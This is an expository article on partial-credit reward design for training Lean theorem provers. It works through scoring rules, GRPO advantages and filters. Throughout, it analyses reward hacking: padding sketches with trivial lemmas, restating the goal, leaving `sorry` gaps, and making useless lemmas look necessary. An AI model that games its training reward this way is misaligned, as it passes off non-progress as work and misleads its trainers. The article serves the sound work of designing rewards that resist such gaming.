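# Partial credit for proved subgoals and lemmas when training formal theorem provers

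## Subgoals, lemmas and the lack of reward for unfinished proofs

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Current work usually pairs a prover with a proof assistant. The prover, typically a language model, writes candidate proofs in a formal language. The proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, checks every step and accepts or rejects the result. Mathematicians used proof assistants well before language models existed, for instance to check proofs of the Four Color Theorem and the Kepler conjecture. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) describes a much faster recent case, in which a team of Anthropic's AI agents, with occasional human direction, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

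Many provers improve through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward for a proof is usually all or nothing, so a proof that is nine tenths complete gets the same reward as gibberish, and the prover learns nothing from a theorem it never finishes proving. One proposed remedy is partial credit, which rewards the prover for each intermediate statement it proves, even if it doesn't prove the theorem. However, the prover may learn to produce intermediate statements that are easy to prove but useless.

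### Goals, tactics and lemmas

The examples here are in Lean 4, which Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, calls the focal point of current AI-driven proof methods. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, makes the final check of a proof. If it accepts the proof, that exact formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports (The Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). Lean cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant.

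Take a small theorem: for every natural number n greater than 0, the number n³ + 5n is divisible by 6. In Lean it looks like this, with the vertical bar standing for "divides" and h naming the hypothesis, the assumption that the proof may use:

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n
```

A prover proves a theorem by writing a series of tactics. A tactic is a single proof command that either closes the current goal or replaces it with new ones, called subgoals. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes the process as a tree in which a tactic turns one goal into a list of goals, possibly empty, and the original goal counts as proved only when every goal on the list does. The standard example is induction, which splits a claim about all natural numbers into a base case and an inductive step. A prover can work on the two separately, but it needs both. If it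 closes the base case and gets stuck on the inductive step, it has proved one subgoal but not the theorem.

Subgoals can arise in two ways, and the difference matters for rewards. With induction, Lean computes the subgoals from the goal, and the prover has little control over them. With the `have` tactic, the prover can state any claim in the middle of a proof, prove it, and use it from then on. A lemma does the same job outside the proof, as a separate statement with its own name and proof. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math team, 2025) gives a toy example, the theorem 1 + 2 = 3, written once with two `have` steps inside the proof and once with two lemmas before it. The mathematics is the same, but with lemmas a system can compile, store and reuse each one independently, and can immediately identify which ones still lack a proof.

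### A proof with holes in it

Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, for the unwritten parts of a proof. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes it as a temporary placeholder. It closes any goal it is used on, with a warning, so that a proof outline still compiles while pieces are missing. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual, `sorry` relies on an axiom called sorryAx that can prove anything.

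With `sorry` a prover can write down a plan and have Lean check the plan. A reasonable plan for the example uses the fact that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6:

```lean
lemma by_two (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by sorry
lemma by_three (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by sorry

theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have h2 := by_two n
  have h3 := by_three n
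  omega
```

The last tactic, `omega`, solves linear arithmetic problems, and here it derives divisibility by 6 from divisibility by 2 and by 3. A file like this is a sketch, a proof of the theorem that Lean checks while assuming the lemmas. The decomposition consists of the lemmas and the argument that they imply the theorem, and each lemma without a proof is a gap. The proof of `six_divides` is locally correct, meaning that Lean accepts it if the lemmas are assumed. It becomes globally correct once the lemmas are proved too.

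Both are true, and both are easier than the theorem. For `by_two`, note that n³ and 5n are odd when n is odd and even when n is even, so their sum is always even. For `by_three`, write the number as n(n² + 5). If 3 does not divide n, then n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and n² + 5 is a multiple of 3. (Neither argument needs the hypothesis 0 < n. The theorem holds for n = 0 too.)

The accepted sketch proves nothing, though, until those arguments are in the file. If one replaces the two lemmas with the single lemma 0 = 1 and leaves its proof as `sorry`, Lean will accept a proof of the theorem from it, since anything follows from a falsehood. The Lean Language Reference points out that the editor shows check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even when the lemmas it depends on contain `sorry`. One has to run `#print axioms` to see sorryAx among the dependencies. Anyone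 who computes a reward from Lean's output has to check these dependencies, or a sketch will earn the same reward as a complete proof.

A proof sketch can come from a failed proof instead of a plan. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that takes a failed proof, replaces the blocks where Lean reports errors with `sorry`, and treats each `sorry` as a new subgoal to prove in the same way. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) reports that formal proving relies increasingly on human-designed workflows for planning and decomposition, and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) lists five systems built around explicit proof plans: Draft-Sketch-Prove, Hilbert, Seed-Prover, Goedel-Architect and LEAP. The trend may not last, since *h1* also found that a simple loop with no imposed decomposition often matched or beat the specialized workflows when both ran the same model.

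### Why a failed attempt teaches nothing

The standard training signal does not reflect this structure. Yao describes the reward in theorem proving as typically a binary signal on completed proofs, which is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is hard to cheat, because a complete proof of the right statement is what the trainer wants. Its weakness is that it gives no credit for partial progress on hard theorems. If a prover writes the sketch above, proves `by_two`, and fails on `by_three`, its reward is 0, the same as for an attempt that did not compile.

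How much this hurts depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used to train a Lean prover. For each theorem the model writes a group of G attempts, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

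$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. He and colleagues used groups of 32. If one attempt out of 32 succeeds, its advantage comes to about 5.6, and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18, so the model moves sharply towards the one proof that worked. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then gets no update from that theorem, apart from a separate penalty term that keeps it close to its starting point. (The same happens if all 32 succeed, but then there is less left to learn.)

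Groups in which every attempt fails are common on the problems one would most like the model to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^G, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. For a theorem that the model can prove once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 contains no successful proof about 97% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with near-zero success the "dead zone" of GRPO. In its experiments, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard reasoning problems even with sixteen attempts at each, which left much of the training material in that zone.

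One response is to train the prover on problems other than the theorems it cannot prove. He and colleagues kept about 10,000 of some 140,000 formal statements, choosing those that an earlier search, which used a great deal of compute, had shown to be solvable. They reasoned that unsolvable problems give no useful gradient. ByteDance's team instead had a model write easier variants of the problems that were too hard, and added those to the training set.

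Partial credit can break the tie. If an attempt earns some reward for proving `by_two`, attempts in a group can receive different rewards even when none of them proves the theorem. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus cancels out when no attempt in the group completes the proof. If one attempt out of 32 earns a bonus of 0.01 and the other 31 earn nothing, that attempt gets an advantage of about 5.6, the same as if it had proved the theorem. A designer therefore can't make a bonus that rewards the wrong thing harmless by making it small. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, leave out the division, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

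### Three suspect moves

What would badly aimed credit look like? Here is a second sketch of the same theorem, which Lean also accepts:

```lean
lemma pos_copy (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < n := h
lemma side_fact (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
lemma reordered (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ 5 * n + n ^ 3 := by sorry

theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have h1 := pos_copy n h
  have h2 := side_fact n
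  have h3 := reordered n h
  omega
```

The lemma `pos_copy` has the theorem's own hypothesis as its conclusion, so its proof is one letter long. `side_fact` is a true statement about natural numbers that has nothing to do with divisibility. Both are padding lemmas, which are true and easy to prove but don't help prove the theorem. The third lemma, `reordered`, is a restated goal. It is the theorem with its two terms swapped, so it is as hard to prove as the original, and it is the only gap. This sketch still has a higher share of proved lemmas (two of three) than the honest sketch has when a prover has done half the real work (one of two).

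Banning these moves by their form would also catch innocent ones. Some proofs need n + 0 = n, and swapping the terms of a sum is an ordinary step when a library theorem expects them in the other order. Provers also go round in circles without any bonus for doing so. In a representative run of Kripner and Straka's system, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal equivalent to one already on the path from the theorem, and the system discarded them. Its reward gave no incentive to loop, since it fell with the depth of the proof. The filter compares goals as text, ignoring differences in goal order, names and spacing, so it would treat a goal with the terms of a sum swapped, like `reordered`, as new.

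Logical equivalence to the theorem does not distinguish a restated goal from a real decomposition either, because `by_two` and `by_three` together are also equivalent to the theorem. The two sketches differ in how much work remains, which depends on what is hard for the prover being used. The kernel certifies that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful or that the rest of the proof has become easier. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) also notes this limit for the checking of sketches.

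If anything, lemmas that are easier to prove tend to be less useful. *Seed-Prover* can build up a pool of several thousand proved lemmas around a single hard problem, and its developers observed that the lemmas most attempts failed to prove were often crucial to the final proof. A fixed reward for each proved lemma steers a prover towards the easy ones instead.

### Proving a lemma and proposing one

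All three moves are choices about which lemmas to write down. A prover that is given `by_two` to prove cannot make any of them, so it matters a lot whether the reward is for proving a lemma or for proposing it.

When a dataset or another model supplies the statement, rewarding the prover for proving it is just an outcome reward on a smaller theorem, and the same safeguards apply. Lean ships with a tool called comparator, which takes a file of statements written in a trusted environment and checks that a submitted solution proves exactly those statements, with no extra axioms, so the prover cannot substitute an easier one. The statements may still be useless for the larger theorem, but that comes from how they were chosen, and training the prover harder will not make them worse.

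A reward for proposing statements can't be checked against such a file, because the prover writes the statement that its own reward depends on. Training therefore needs another way to judge whether the statement was worth writing. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which presents a system that proves programs correct, describes rewards for both proof attempts and the quality of decompositions.

Working systems often separate proposing lemmas from proving them. The prover in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses one prompt to break a problem into lemmas and another to prove them. Seed-Prover 1.5, as *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes it, has separate agents for the informal proof, the sketch and the Lean proof. In the original *Seed-Prover*, a proposer module suggests 10 to 50 conjectures at a time about a problem before a solution is known, and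 proving or refuting them is a separate step. In training, the model received a reward of 1 if it proved the formal statement and 0 otherwise. A formatting penalty encouraged it to write lemmas before the main proof, but it received no extra reward for each lemma it proved.

Partial credit is hard to get right when a single model writes the sketch, proves what it can of it, and receives a reward for each proved lemma. Although the reward is nominally only for proving, the model also chooses the lemmas, so it can increase its reward either by getting better at proofs or by choosing statements that need less proving.

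## What different scoring rules pay for: theory and a worked example

The reward a prover gets for easy or useless lemmas depends on how the trainer scores an unfinished proof sketch. The divisibility theorem is small enough to work through several scoring rules by hand.

This example compares two unfinished sketches of the theorem. In the genuine sketch, the prover has split the theorem into `by_two` and `by_three`, proved `by_two`, and got stuck on `by_three`. In the padded sketch, it has written and proved nine filler lemmas like `side_fact`, and the only unproved step is `reordered`, which restates the goal.

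Some of the rules also depend on how hard each open lemma is. Suppose that in a single attempt this prover has a 0.25 chance of proving `by_two`, a 0.4 chance of proving `by_three`, and a 0.1 chance of proving the whole theorem. `reordered` is the theorem with its terms swapped, so its chance is also 0.1. These numbers are invented but consistent, since the chance of proving both halves in one attempt is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 if the two are independent.

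### Four rules for one theorem

The table gives each sketch's score under four rules, and the honest split's score before the prover has proved either half. A proved lemma counts as having a chance of 1.

| Rule | Honest split, nothing proved | Honest split, `by_two` proved | Nine padding lemmas and a restated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lemmas proved | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Fraction of lemmas proved | 0 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
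| Product of the chances | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the hardest remaining lemma | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Counting proved lemmas is the worst of these rules, since a prover can keep raising its score by writing trivial ones. Using the fraction of lemmas proved caps the score but doesn't fix how sketches are ranked, since a sketch with k padding lemmas and one gap scores k/(k + 1).

Even when nobody is padding, the fraction rewards splitting a lemma that is already proved and penalizes splitting one that isn't. If the prover splits `by_two` into an even case and an odd case and proves both, its score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although it has done no more mathematics. If it instead splits `by_three` into three cases, according to the remainder of n on division by 3, its score falls to 1/4 until it proves one of them, even though a mathematician stuck on `by_three` would try such a split next.

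The product rule reverses the ranking of the two sketches. Each padding lemma multiplies the score by 1, and the restated goal contributes 0.1, the theorem's score before the prover wrote anything. The padded sketch therefore stays at 0.1, while the unpadded one rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

Scoring by the hardest remaining lemma gives the same order but rewards different steps. Under the product rule, the honest split doesn't raise the score until the prover proves one of its halves. The hardest-lemma rule raises the score to 0.25 straight away, because the hardest piece is now easier than the theorem was. That matters to a trainer who wants to reward a good decomposition before its lemmas have proofs, as in Goedel-Code-Prover. But if the prover had proved `by_three` first, the product would have risen from 0.1 to 0.25 without any change in the hardest-lemma score. The hardest-lemma rule also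 ignores the number of gaps. A sketch with ten open lemmas at 0.4 each scores 0.4, the same as a sketch with one, whereas the product falls to about 0.0001.

Both of the better rules depend on estimates that are hard to get right. One way to get them is to attempt each open lemma several times and count successes. For a lemma with a chance of 0.1, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, which makes the product 0. For the very hard theorems that made partial credit attractive, nearly every open lemma would be estimated at 0, so the reward would again be almost always 0. Alternatively, a second model can estimate the chance from the lemma's statement. This gives a usable number for every lemma, but the prover can then raise its reward by finding statements that the second model overrates.

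### Products and minimums in proof search

Systems that search for proofs tactic by tactic have used both rules for some time. They use the score to choose which branch to explore.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) defines the value of a goal as the product of the values of all the open goals below it. A closed goal has value 1, and an open goal's value is a critic model's estimate of the probability that it is provable. In the paper's example, a goal splits into three pieces. One is closed, one is open with an estimated value of 0.1, and the third is also open, so the original goal's value is 1 × 0.1 × the value of the third.

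The same work shows how much the quality of the estimates matters. On a set of mathematical identities, the full system proved 78.1% of the statements at least once during training. Without the critic it proved 65.6%. With a cruder critic, which learned to give 1 to every goal the search had closed and 0 to every other goal, it proved 63.1%, so bad estimates were slightly worse than none. (On a second test set, in the formal system Metamath, the cruder critic did nearly as well as the good one.)

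*QEDCartographer* (2024), a prover for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), addresses the padding problem, starting from the observation that simple intermediate rewards can encourage unhelpful behavior. An agent rewarded for simplifying the goal might learn to run `exfalso` every time. This tactic replaces the goal with "False", which is as simple as a goal can be but usually impossible to prove. An agent penalized for errors might learn to run `simpl` over and over, because it never fails.

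QEDCartographer instead measures the value of a goal by the number of steps needed to finish it. A goal that needs k more steps has value γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. When a tactic produces several goals, the system multiplies their values, so the steps add up:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \gamma \prod_{s' \in f(s,a)} V(s')$$

Here f(s, a) is the set of goals that remain after tactic a is applied to goal s. With γ = 0.9, a base case one step from done has value 0.9, an inductive step five steps from done has value 0.59, and the pair has value 0.53, or 0.9⁶. If a tactic closes the goal, no goals remain, so the empty product is 1 and the value is γ. The formula therefore rewards finishing a goal without an explicit bonus.

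A padding lemma takes one step to state and one to prove, so adding one multiplies the value by 0.9² = 0.81. Adding nine multiplies it by 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. Because no value is above 1, an agent can't gain by creating a goal and then closing it. Restating a goal also loses value, because it uses a step and leaves just as many to go. This scoring protects against padding without a filter to detect it, but only as far as the learned values are accurate.

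The best-known system to score a split goal by its hardest part is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, which solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the agent a reward of −1 for each tactic. When a goal splits into independent subgoals, its return is the minimum of their returns, which is the return of the longest branch. If `by_two` takes 4 tactics and `by_three` takes 9, the sum of their returns is −13 and the minimum is −9. Hubert and colleagues call the sum the more natural choice, but they chose the minimum because it encourages the agent to split goals into parts of balanced difficulty. A split into 12 tactics and 1 has the same sum as a split into 7 and 6, but its minimum is −12 rather than −7.

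### How much work a lemma saves

Balance matters because a trainer wants to know how much work remains, and neither rule measures exactly that. If each attempt at a lemma succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the prover needs 1/p attempts on average. Proving the example theorem directly takes 10 attempts. Proving the two halves separately takes 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, and once the prover has proved `by_two`, only 2.5 remain. The padded sketch still needs 10. Splitting the theorem into these two halves therefore saves 3.5 attempts before the prover has proved anything, and the product rule does not count that saving.

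Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this into theorems in *Prover Agent*. They suppose that a theorem depends on m facts and that the model proves each one with probability p in a single attempt. They also assume that successes on different facts within an attempt are independent, and that the model is more likely to prove a combination of facts when it already has proofs of those facts.

A direct proof has to get all m facts right at once, which happens with probability pᵐ, so the number of attempts needed grows like p⁻ᵐ. With lemmas, the model can retry each group of facts separately and keep the groups it has proved, so the attempts needed for each group add rather than multiply. The total then grows like p⁻ˢ, where s is the number of facts in the largest group. That group may be the biggest lemma or the set of facts that no lemma covers.

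To see the size of the effect, take ten facts with a chance of 1/2 each. Allow a 1% chance of failure at each stage, and suppose the model combines finished lemmas into a proof half the time. Putting these numbers into Baba and colleagues' formula gives:

| Lemmas | Attempts needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| None (direct proof) | 4,700 |
| Two lemmas of five facts each | 310 |
| One lemma of nine facts and one of a single fact | 2,400 |
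| One lemma containing all ten facts | 4,800 |

The lemma in the last row restates the goal. Using it takes slightly more effort than using no lemma, because the prover does the same work and then has to write one more step. A padding lemma covers none of the ten facts, so it saves no attempts and adds at most a few.

The middle rows illustrate their result on balance. If the lemmas together cover a fixed set of facts, proving them takes the fewest attempts when they are as close as possible to equal difficulty, because the total depends mostly on the hardest lemma. This gives some mathematical support to AlphaProof's choice of the minimum.

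They also prove that lemmas reduce the number of attempts when p is below some threshold, though lemmas may not help on easy problems. With ten facts at a chance of 0.9 each, a direct proof succeeds after about 2.9 attempts on average, while two lemmas of five facts each need about 3.4 in total, and the model still has to combine them. Baba and colleagues' system accordingly tries a direct proof first and writes lemmas only if that fails. However, the threshold can be zero. For a restated goal, it is zero if the permitted chance of failure is the same at both stages, so restating the goal is then never worthwhile, however hard the problem is.

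The exponential saving depends on the independence assumption. `by_two` and `by_three` can both be proved by checking the possible remainders of n, and a prover that finds this technique for one will probably find it for the other. If every attempt got either all the facts right or all of them wrong, a direct proof would succeed with probability p instead of pᵐ, and splitting would save nothing. Real theorems presumably fall between that case and full independence, so the exponential saving is best read as the upper end of the range. The theorems also take the lemmas as given, so they don't count the attempts needed to find a correct decomposition, which may be the hard part.

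Baba and colleagues also describe lemmas that help without being part of any decomposition. To prove that n² + an is even for every odd a, it can help to look first at a = 1 and a = 3. Neither case need appear in the final proof, but either can show which method works. They model this as uncertainty over proof strategies. If the model starts with uncertainty H₀ about which strategy is right, and its experiments with lemmas supply an amount of information I about it, then the chance that one further attempt succeeds is at least

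$$r \, e^{-H_0 + I}$$

where r is the lowest success rate of any strategy once chosen. With eight equally likely strategies and no information, this comes to r/8. One bit of information doubles it to r/4.

They report a case in which a lemma about n = 3 led the model to an induction approach, after direct attempts that followed no plan. The overall gain was small. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition mathematics, adding the lemma stage raised the best version's success rate from 86.9% to 88.1%, or about three problems, while the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 260. On the harder PutnamBench, the number of problems solved rose from 20 to 25 out of 659. The experiments involved no training, so they are evidence that lemmas can help a prover, but they don't test whether rewarding lemmas would teach it to write good ones.

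### Why logic alone cannot pick out a useful lemma

Estimating difficulty takes a lot of compute and is unreliable, so a usefulness test that Lean could run by itself would be convenient. When Lean accepts a sketch, it already checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, but this doesn't show that the lemmas are useful, because a lemma that just restates the theorem also passes.

A rule that rejects any lemma logically equivalent to the theorem would reject every proved lemma once the theorem itself is proved, because Lean can show that any two proved statements imply each other, whatever they are about. For example, `side_fact`, which states that n + 0 = n, is equivalent in this sense to the divisibility theorem, since one can derive the theorem from it by ignoring it and proving the theorem from scratch.

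As that derivation suggests, logic can establish that a proof exists, but not how much work it takes. A lemma saves work if proving it and then using it to prove the theorem is easier than proving the theorem directly. Given `reordered`, the theorem takes one tactic, but `reordered` is as hard to prove as the theorem itself. `side_fact` is easy to prove, but the theorem is as hard to prove with it as without it.

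Another idea is to delete each lemma in turn and see whether the sketch still compiles. This would remove the padding lemmas in the example, since `omega` never needed them. It would keep `reordered`, because without it the proof fails. A prover can also make padding necessary with very little effort:

```lean
lemma reordered' (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) (e : n + 0 = n) :
    6 ∣ 5 * n + n ^ 3 := by sorry
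```

This version has an extra hypothesis, e, that its proof doesn't use. To apply the lemma, the theorem must now supply a proof of n + 0 = n, which `side_fact` provides. Deleting `side_fact` breaks the sketch, so the test counts it as useful.

Practical filters therefore combine several checks, including some measure of difficulty. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains models to improve existing proofs, discards a new goal if it repeats an earlier goal, merely wraps the goal it came from, or can be closed by a single automated tactic. It also discards goals whose results the rest of the proof never uses. The single-tactic check is a crude estimate of difficulty, and would discard `side_fact` no matter how the sketch used it. The check for unused results would also discard Baba and colleagues' special cases, which can help the prover find a proof without appearing in it.

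### What GRPO does with the scores

A scoring rule's effect on training also depends on how the training method converts scores into updates. GRPO compares each attempt's score with those of the other attempts in its group, which has some surprising consequences when the rule is badly chosen.

This example is calculated by hand, without a training run. Suppose the prover makes four attempts at the divisibility theorem, and the trainer uses the fraction rule. Three attempts are unpadded sketches with one of two lemmas proved, and they score 0.5 each. The fourth is the padded sketch, which scores 0.9. A complete proof would score 1. Assume there are no other rewards or penalties, every part of an attempt receives the same advantage, and σ is the standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size.

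The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.173. Each honest attempt gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.6)/0.173 ≈ −0.58, and the padded one gets (0.9 − 0.6)/0.173 ≈ +1.73. Training therefore makes the padded attempt more likely, although it made no progress, and makes the three that made real progress less likely.

Making partial credit smaller doesn't help, since the division by σ cancels its size. The trainer might instead subtract a fixed penalty from every failed attempt, as *TacticZero* (2021) does with a penalty of 5 meant to discourage irrelevant progress, though with a different training method. Under GRPO the penalty cancels too. If every reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, then the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so

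$$\frac{(ar + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and every advantage is the same as before. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ so as never to divide by zero, so a bonus small enough to be comparable with that constant would start to fade.) A fixed penalty cancels even in the versions of GRPO that leave out the division, because the subtraction of the mean removes it.

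If a complete proof replaces one of the honest attempts, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The complete proof then gets about +1.21, and the two honest partial attempts get −0.99 each. The padded attempt still gains +0.77, but the size of the bonus now matters, as the table shows.

| Rewards for the four attempts | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|
| All fail: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 (padded) | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
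| The same, partial credit divided by 100 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| The same, 5 subtracted from each failure | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| One success: 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 (padded) | +1.21, −0.99, −0.99, +0.77 |
| The same, partial credit divided by 10 | +1.73, −0.61, −0.61, −0.51 |
| The same, 5 subtracted from each failure | +1.73, −0.63, −0.63, −0.46 |
| All fail, product rule: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 (padded) | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

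With one success in the group, multiplying partial credit by anything less than about 0.59 makes the padded attempt's advantage negative. Both remedies therefore work in groups that contain a complete proof, where the prover already had something to learn from. They have no effect in groups where every attempt fails, which are the groups partial credit is meant for. In those groups, a rule helps only if it ranks the attempts correctly. The product rule does, and its advantages are the mirror image of the fraction rule's.

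The ceiling on the fraction rule doesn't help much either. Suppose three of the prover's four attempts have nine padding lemmas each and the fourth has nineteen. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and the fourth attempt again gets an advantage of +1.73. The ten extra lemmas raise the reward by only 0.05, but training pushes towards padding as strongly as before.

A lone padded attempt has more influence in a larger group. With the 32 candidate proofs per theorem that *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses, the padded attempt's advantage would be about 5.6 instead of 1.73.

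All of this assumes that the prover sometimes writes padded sketches. Training can only reinforce what the model already produces, and we can't get the frequency of padding from the arithmetic. If one attempt in a thousand is padded, only about 3% of groups of 32 will contain one. But each of those groups makes padding more likely, so the rate rises as training continues.

### A published reward for proofs with gaps

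At least one publicly documented reward function gives credit to a proof that contains `sorry`. It is part of Reward Kit, Fireworks AI's library of ready-made reward functions. The company's *Reward Functions Overview* recommends it for evaluating formal proofs in Lean and shows it with the `check_partial_progress` option switched on.

In Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions*, an incomplete proof, meaning one that contains `sorry` or `admitted`, scores between 0.1 and 0.4. A complete proof scores between 0.5 and 0.9, or 1.0 if it matches a supplied answer. In the document's example, a proof by induction with the base case done and the inductive step left as `sorry` scores 0.25.

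Within the range for incomplete proofs, the score rises with the number of tactics, so it is not credit for proving the base case. Of the other rules, this is closest to counting lemmas, but it is weaker because a tactic counts even if it proves nothing. In the divisibility example, each padding lemma adds a `have` line to the main proof, which raises the tactic count by one. A second, more elaborate function adds up to 0.3 for using subgoals and up to 0.2 for the depth of the proof's structure. If those bonuses also apply to incomplete proofs, which the documentation doesn't specify, a proof with a gap could score 0.9.

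*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports no obvious improvement from a reward based on tactic counts, one of several structural rewards tested. The idea was that fewer tactics often mean a more streamlined proof. According to Baba and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a binary reward for correctness and a consistency penalty, so the name of the Fireworks function doesn't mean that DeepSeek used that function's scoring.

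The examples in the Fireworks documentation also make it unclear whether Lean is involved at all. They are meant to state the formula for the sum of the first n natural numbers, but in Lean's library `range n` runs from 0 to n − 1. For n = 1 the sum is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the statement is false. The second example gives a full proof of this statement, and its last step equates (d² + 3d)/2 with (d² + 3d + 2)/2. Lean would reject that proof, but its listed score is 0.85. The documentation labels the scores as example outputs, so they may not have come from a real run. They are still consistent with its description of a complete proof as one that doesn't use `sorry` or `admitted`.

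## Experiments that pay for each subgoal closed in a step-by-step proof

Some provers write a proof one tactic at a time, and the proof assistant lists the remaining goals after each tactic. A trainer can therefore reward a tactic as soon as it closes a goal, before the whole proof is finished. Each step the proof assistant accepts is sound but can still be pointless, and whether such a step earns credit depends on how the trainer sets the rewards.

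### Rewards for creating and solving subgoals

*TacticZero*, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, is an early example. It learned from the statements of theorems, without human proofs, using these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A tactic produces new subgoals | +0.1 |
| A tactic solves a subgoal | +0.2 |
| Any other step, such as an error or no change | −0.1 |
| The attempt runs out of steps without a proof | −5 |
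| The agent proves a theorem with an above-average success rate so far | +5 |
| The agent proves any other theorem | +15 |

Its developers added the penalty of 5 so that the agent would be less inclined to "maximize the reward by making irrelevant progress". However, the agent can still finish a failed attempt with a positive total. Creating a subgoal and solving it takes two steps and earns 0.3, while a step that achieves nothing loses 0.1. A failed attempt always uses all 50 steps, so the agent breaks even with 20 such pairs if the other 10 steps achieve nothing. With 25 pairs it finishes on +2.5, while an attempt in which no step achieves anything finishes on about −10.

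A proof still receives a higher reward than either, so the penalty favors proofs when the agent can find them. On a theorem the agent never proves, every attempt gets the same penalty of 5, which cancels out on average, much as a fixed penalty does under GRPO.

The agent may not be able to produce 20 pairs. None of its nine tactics lets it state a lemma, so it can't state `side_fact` repeatedly. The developers also point out that repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing, which brings a 0.1 penalty each time.

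The agent can still split goals needlessly. *TacticZero* gives the example of the goal "p implies that q implies p", where p and q are each true or false. The tactic `simp` proves this in one step, for a reward of 0.2. The agent could instead split the goal into a case where p is true and a case where p is false, then run `simp` on both, which takes three steps and earns 0.5. The agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so the two extra steps also reduce the value of the final reward, by about 0.1 if it is 5 and about 0.3 if it is 15. Splitting the goal therefore increases the total discounted reward on theorems the agent already proves often, and leaves it roughly unchanged on the rest.

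TacticZero was tested on 268 theorems known to be provable with its nine tactics. It proved 132 of them, while three conventional provers (E, Vampire and Z3) proved 112 between them. Its successful proofs averaged five tactics, so the subgoal rewards didn't make those proofs very long. But the developers' ablation study compared only search strategies. It didn't include a version trained without the subgoal rewards, so the results don't show whether those rewards helped.

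In a student project at Stanford, Sena (2025), *Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge*, compared two step rewards on two very simple theorems in a simulated version of Lean. One reward gave 2 points for each correct step. The other gave up to 5 for each critical step, with heavier penalties for mistakes and a deduction for time. The more detailed reward led to faster learning and worked better when the agent had few steps available. With more steps, the simpler reward did about as well and sometimes better. A step counted as correct if it followed a known proof, so pointless steps earned nothing, but a trainer can't use that test on a theorem without a known proof.

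### Rewards that cancel out

TacticZero rewards the agent both for opening a subgoal and for closing it. A trainer could instead charge the agent for each subgoal it opens and refund the charge when it closes one. This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The trainer assigns each state of the proof a number Φ, its potential, and rewards a step from state s to state s′ with

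$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the rewards over an attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial one, whatever happened in between. An agent can't gain by going round in a circle, and under the 1999 paper's assumptions the extra rewards don't change which strategies are best.

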